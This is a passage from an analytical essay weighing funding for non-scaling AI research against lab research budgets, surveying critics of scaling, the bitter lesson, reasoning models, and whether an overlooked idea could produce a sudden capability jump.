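| Also SSI, before Nvidia invested | $13.0 billion | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Also Nvidia's reported $5 billion | $18.0 billion | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Also two rounds still under negotiation | $19.7 billion | 7.5% | 1.2% |

The last row adds Emulate's $700 million and $1 billion for Physical Intelligence, a robotics company with no revenue. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted at least $1 billion. Physical Intelligence is a borderline case because robots are an unusual application but its models have a lot in common with language models.

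The lab figure leaves out OpenAI's earlier rounds, xAI, and everything Google and Meta spend on their own models, which makes the ratios to lab funding too high. But the totals for other approaches are also too low, because they leave out small and undisclosed rounds and work inside the big companies. Google DeepMind built Genie, Meta paid for years of JEPA research, and Nvidia built Cosmos. Those budgets aren't public, and they could plausibly exceed everything the ten startups have raised.

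Research budgets are a better standard of comparison, because most capex and much of the labs' money pays for serving customers. If the ten companies spend their $6 billion over three years, that is $2 billion a year, and including SSI and Nvidia's investment raises it to $6 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were together using research compute worth about $45 billion a year in late 2026, if OpenAI still devotes half of its planned $50 billion budget to research and Anthropic's figure is near the middle of its plausible range. On those assumptions, spending on other approaches is 4 to 13 percent of the two leading labs' spending on research compute. That is roughly ten times the percentage relative to capex, so other approaches seem much less neglected than the capex figures suggest.

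### Is that too little?

A small share of AI investment can still be enough for other approaches, because early work on an idea is cheap. Even at the high end of cost estimates, AMI Labs' $1.03 billion would cover the computing for 500 projects like the transformer or more than 100 like GPT-3.

The funding is especially large per employee. SSI had 33 people on LinkedIn in July, so its $7 billion came to more than $200 million each. Flapping Airplanes has about $40 million or more for each of its couple of dozen employees. If it paid 24 people Anthropic's average, they would cost about $31 million a year, and after three years the company would still have roughly $900 million of its October round. At $2 an hour, that would keep about 17,000 H100s running for all three years, which should be enough for a company whose purpose is to need less computing.

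Lack of money therefore doesn't seem to be holding back the few companies that investors have backed. The more likely problem is that the money goes to too few kinds of research. Four companies have about three-quarters of the $6 billion, and world-model companies have 45 percent of it. Publicly known funding for program synthesis and energy-based models is very small by comparison. Investors also seem to prefer famous researchers and ideas with visible uses in robots, games or design. An unknown researcher with an odd theory of learning may still find it hard to raise $2 million, which would be enough for a serious first test.

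Christiano predicted that people would invest heavily in a promising new approach well before it overtook the old one. Investors have moved quickly. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars before its first quarter was over, and the valuation of Flapping Airplanes quadrupled in nine months. But investors had few results to go on, so they were mostly responding to the founders' reputations and arguments. These investments don't show whether they would also respond quickly to a good result from an obscure team, which is the question that bears on how well the field finds neglected ideas.

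### Results so far

World Labs has the clearest product, Marble, which it released in November 2025. Metavert's *World Labs vs Ami Labs* describes Marble as a commercial tool that creates explorable 3D environments from text and images. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, finds that its uses so far look more like demonstrations than a focused business. Nothing about Marble suggests a route to general intelligence that language models lack, though it may be too early to tell.

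AMI Labs has no product. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". It has looked into manufacturing and biomedicine, and it works with the healthcare company Nabla. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but also found current models brittle.

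SSI had released no notable models or papers by July and had not announced a model by early December. Nvidia's engineers saw its research before the company invested, which is some evidence that SSI has found something. But Nvidia also sells chips to SSI, so its praise is not impartial.

Two of the older companies have moved closer to conventional models. Liquid AI's LFM2 models, released in 2025 for phones and laptops, learn by predicting text. They use the transformer's attention operation in 6 of their 16 layers and a simpler operation in the other 10. This mix makes them efficient on small devices, but they differ considerably from the roundworm-inspired networks the company began with. Sakana's best-known system, the AI Scientist, writes research papers with the help of other companies' language models. In 2025, one of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. When Sakana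 raised more money that November, it planned to develop AI for Japanese finance and defense, a more conventional business than its original research.

Large developers can also adopt parts of rival designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, a language model from 2025, replaced standard attention with GatedDeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. If large developers can do this so easily, a successful alternative may become part of mainstream language models instead of replacing them, and its discoverers may never need to raise a billion dollars themselves.

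Most of these companies received substantial funding only recently, so it is too soon to treat their limited results as evidence of saturation. About three-quarters of the $6 billion arrived in 2026, and several of the companies are less than a year old. DeepMind, by comparison, was five years old when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

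## Does the focus on scaling leave conceptual gains unused?

Several leading researchers think that the success of language models has drawn money, computing and talent away from better ideas. Some of them now run companies that look for those ideas, so they have a financial interest in the claim as well as expertise. Even if a field has left good ideas unused, they may all be too small to cause a jump, and the evidence for unused ideas is much stronger than the evidence for a jump.

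### The critics of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who runs SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that AI researchers tried many different things from 2012 to 2020, and that nearly everyone then scaled up the same recipe until about 2025. He said that by then there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He thought the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

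Sutskever expects developers to run out of text for pretraining and thinks models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A more gifted classmate does very well after 100 hours and goes on to a better career. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but hardly for mathematics or programming, so he suspects people have a better general way of learning. A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while Alibaba trained its Qwen models on more than 100,000 times as many tokens.

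Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its text. By his count, children learn from richer data rather than less of it. In May 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, because large companies already had that work in hand. A month later, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years, though he didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. He argued that OpenAI's success had led labs to stop publishing their best research and had drawn almost everyone into language models.

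Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that extra computing now brings less reliable gains. One of her examples is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and had over 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about four times as much text, so its training took roughly a fifth of the computing used for Falcon, rather than a twentieth. Falcon's developers may also have trained it poorly.

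In a 2025 essay quoted in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker adds that the demand for computing shut universities out of much AI research. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang also argues that universities are in a weaker position, and that industry labs attract ambitious young researchers, because universities couldn't follow the bet on scale. Zhang still thinks the bet was a good one.

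Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the boldest claim. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning method that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which repeats roughly the same circuit 100 million times. The instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and this one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets.

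Byrnes guesses that a machine using such a method could be trained and run at human level on about one gaming GPU. He expects that once the method did anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to take it to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He thinks this would take at most two years, and possibly almost no time.

### Why a sensible lab might keep scaling

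One reason companies might pass up valuable ideas, even with so much money at stake, is that scaling has predictable returns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance tends to improve by a predictable amount each time developers use ten times as much training compute, and this pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. An executive can therefore estimate what the next billion dollars will buy. Sutskever says companies love this because telling researchers to come up with something is much riskier.

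New ideas also tend to reach rivals, so labs try to keep them secret. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model from users in September 2024, partly to protect its lead, but DeepSeek published a model of similar ability four months later. When Patel asked how machines might learn as people do, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

An unfamiliar method must also compete with one that thousands of people have tuned. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) says that much of the skill of training large models is practical knowledge without a good theory behind it, and a new method starts without that knowledge. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a common training recipe by changing one setting, so a new method could be better in principle and still lose a comparison by a factor of two because of tuning. Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware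 Lottery* argues that ideas often succeed when they suit the hardware people already have, which puts new methods that don't suit it at a further disadvantage.

A simple calculation combines these incentives. If an idea has a chance p of working, would be worth V to the whole industry, lets its discoverer keep a share s of that value, and costs C to develop and test fairly, then

expected profit = p × s × V − C

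Suppose a lab can spend $100 million on scaling and reliably get back $120 million, or spend it on an idea with a 5 percent chance of being worth $5 billion.

| Choice | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|
| Scale up the existing method | $20 million |
| Try the idea, counting benefits to the whole industry | $150 million |
| Try the idea, keeping a quarter of the value | −$37.5 million |
| Try the idea, keeping half through secrecy | $25 million |
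| The same, with $50 million of extra tuning | −$25 million |

The figures are invented, but they show how a well-run lab could turn down an idea that would be an excellent investment for the industry. The lab could easily make the opposite decision if the return from scaling fell or if it could keep its method secret for longer.

Labs fund a lot of research, since most of OpenAI's research compute goes to something other than final training runs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that a new architecture will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The incentives are therefore more likely to make labs search for new ideas too narrowly than to stop them from searching.

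### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for relying on computing in *The Bitter Lesson*. He observes that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on people's knowledge of a problem. In 1997 a chess program that searched enormous numbers of positions defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

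Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later limits progress. He identifies search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing power.

Sutton's essay supports new ideas if they are general and improve with more computing, although people often use it to justify scaling up language models. Its argument counts against hand-written rules much more than against a new learning method like the one Byrnes imagines. Sutton's history also contains some evidence of misallocated research, since Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search even though chess programmers had already shown how well it could work.

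Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive amounts of computing but also depend on human knowledge, drawn from a limited supply of text. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models. He also called the field "subject to bandwagons and fashions".

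Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that this was always possible in theory, but in practice people who begin with human knowledge have become locked into that approach and lost to competing ones. The success of reasoning models in mathematics is evidence for Patel's suggestion. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions without learning how the physical world behaves.

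### Can a small team recognize a good idea?

If researchers can judge ideas only in very large experiments, scaling is part of the search for ideas. Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, with 50 ideas and less computing power than its rivals, would know which was the next transformer. The transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

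Sutskever had already pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he equated to about two of today's. At $2 an hour each, two GPUs cost about $35,000 a year. He thought the largest computers help a company build the best system, but it can prove an idea without them. He told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to do this, and that rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

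A lab could test ideas in stages. Giving each of 50 ideas two GPUs for a year would cost $1.75 million, and giving the best five $2 million each would bring the total to about $12 million, not counting salaries. Any of the well-funded startups could afford this. However, the plan would reject ideas that, like chain-of-thought prompting, look useless in small models.

Ideas can also remain undiscovered for reasons other than neglect. Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying without success to work out how the cortex learns. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. The comparison supports his view that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, but it also suggests the obstacle may be difficulty rather than a lack of funding. In that case, moving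 money from scaling to brain-like AI might achieve little.

### What reasoning models show

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a conceptual gain, and they came from OpenAI, a lab known for scaling. Sutskever describes the basic method used to train o1, its first reasoning model. The model works through a problem in a long series of steps, possibly thousands, and a program grades its final answer. Training then makes every step more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed.

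This method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In 64 tries, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6 percent chance of producing a success to reinforce, while one that succeeds once in ten has a 99.9 percent chance. Larger pretrained models probably made reinforcement learning on hard problems practical by raising the success rate per attempt, so scaling helped turn a fairly old idea into an easy gain.

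The gain was large on problems whose answers are easy to check. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised its V3 base model's score on a mathematics competition from 16 to 71 percent. It later reported that the computing for the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, on top of the millions it had spent on V3. OpenAI's o3, which followed o1, scored 76 percent on the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI had, however, trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. Chollet wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced this result.

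Epoch AI compared progress before and after these models arrived. On three of four measures, it found a one-time improvement followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. It could not isolate the cause, because labs also began using more computing when running models at about the same time. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs have not focused on training models for such conditions.

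This case gives some support to both sides. The main ingredients had existed since early 2022, and the final step cost little for anyone with a good base model, so scaling up pretraining alone had left a large gain unused. But OpenAI found it about 18 months after releasing GPT-4 and was reportedly making progress by late 2023, so the incentives toward scaling did not prevent the discovery or delay it for long.

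The discovery also gave labs something new to scale. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which o1's results improve smoothly with more computing power, both in training and when the model answers questions. That made the idea attractive to companies with large clusters. A method that worked best on a few chips would give them less of an advantage, so the labs' pursuit of reasoning models is weak evidence that they would pursue such a method.

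### Predictions that scaling would stall

Warnings that scaling would soon stop working have a poor record. In 2022 Marcus warned of possible "real trouble in Scaling City". He described a manuscript estimating that scaling up to solve BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, would take over a quarter of US electricity use that year. That is more than 110 gigawatts of continuous power, over 50 times what OpenAI's data centers drew at the end of 2025. By then, models had done so well on the hardest BIG-Bench tasks that Google researchers had made a more difficult version.

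Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, made a narrower prediction in 2024 that did better. They argued that models might improve by training on their own attempts in areas such as programming, but that such areas would be exceptions. The faster progress Epoch AI measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, though few good measures exist for other subjects.

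The strongest recent evidence of declining returns is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued it even though its technical improvements fitted the scaling laws. Better text prediction evidently did not add enough value to justify the model's cost.

Overall progress nevertheless continued. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by mid-September 2026. Scores therefore rose by about 17 points a year in the earlier period and 15 in the later one, a difference too small to show a slowdown. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

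These results are compatible with Sutskever's view. Soon after the interview, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reports. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so nobody can test that claim before late 2028.

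Scaling may become less attractive after about 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that keeping up the recent pace of scaling would require a $140 billion training system in 2028 and a $770 billion one in 2030. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, through improvements in chips. Labs would then have more reason to try other methods.

Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, rather than become independent researchers. That already looks doubtful given the mathematical results that OpenAI's model produced in October 2026, mostly from single prompts. But models are still much weaker at choosing research questions, so his prediction may yet hold for the discovery of a new kind of AI.

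### Would an unused idea cause a jump?

Even a very good idea causes a jump only if its gain is worth many years of ordinary progress and arrives before others can catch up. Reasoning models don't clearly meet that standard. If progress became two to three times as fast, the two years after o1 brought four to six years of progress at the old rate, but it was spread over a series of releases.

Byrnes's proposal would be a large jump in training efficiency. He expects his method to need a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Since the computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, those of 2026 would use roughly 250,000 to 600,000 times as much as his method. Even if training efficiency kept tripling every year, ordinary progress would take 11 to 12 years to save that much.

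The brain shows that a physical system can learn this well, but it doesn't show that researchers will find its method all at once. They would probably build a worse version first. If the finished method needed one GPU, a version a thousand times less efficient would need a thousand GPUs, which rent for about $18 million a year. A large lab could easily afford that, and could make the early version more useful by combining it with a language model. Progress would then be fast but visible, much as Christiano expects.

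Byrnes thinks early versions of a brain-like system would attract little attention or money, because to do so they would have to do something that language models can't. He also expects the system's parts to be unimpressive until nearly all of them are in place. Evolution is some evidence against this, since it built the brain in small steps that were presumably useful to animals. But a step that helped an animal find food might be worth nothing to a company that already sells a language model, so this evidence doesn't settle whether investors would notice the method early.

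In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, by contrast, expects labs to avoid the risk of a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue at about the old pace.

Alexander also estimates how soon a new method might arrive, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If the last comparable advance was a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

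a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. A single past interval is a weak basis for a forecast, and the rule predicts only when an advance will come. Whether the advance produces a jump depends on how well its first working version performs and how much computing it needs. If it needs a large cluster, the leading labs can probably absorb it into their existing work, but if it needs only a few GPUs, a small team could develop it without the labs' money and possibly without their knowledge.
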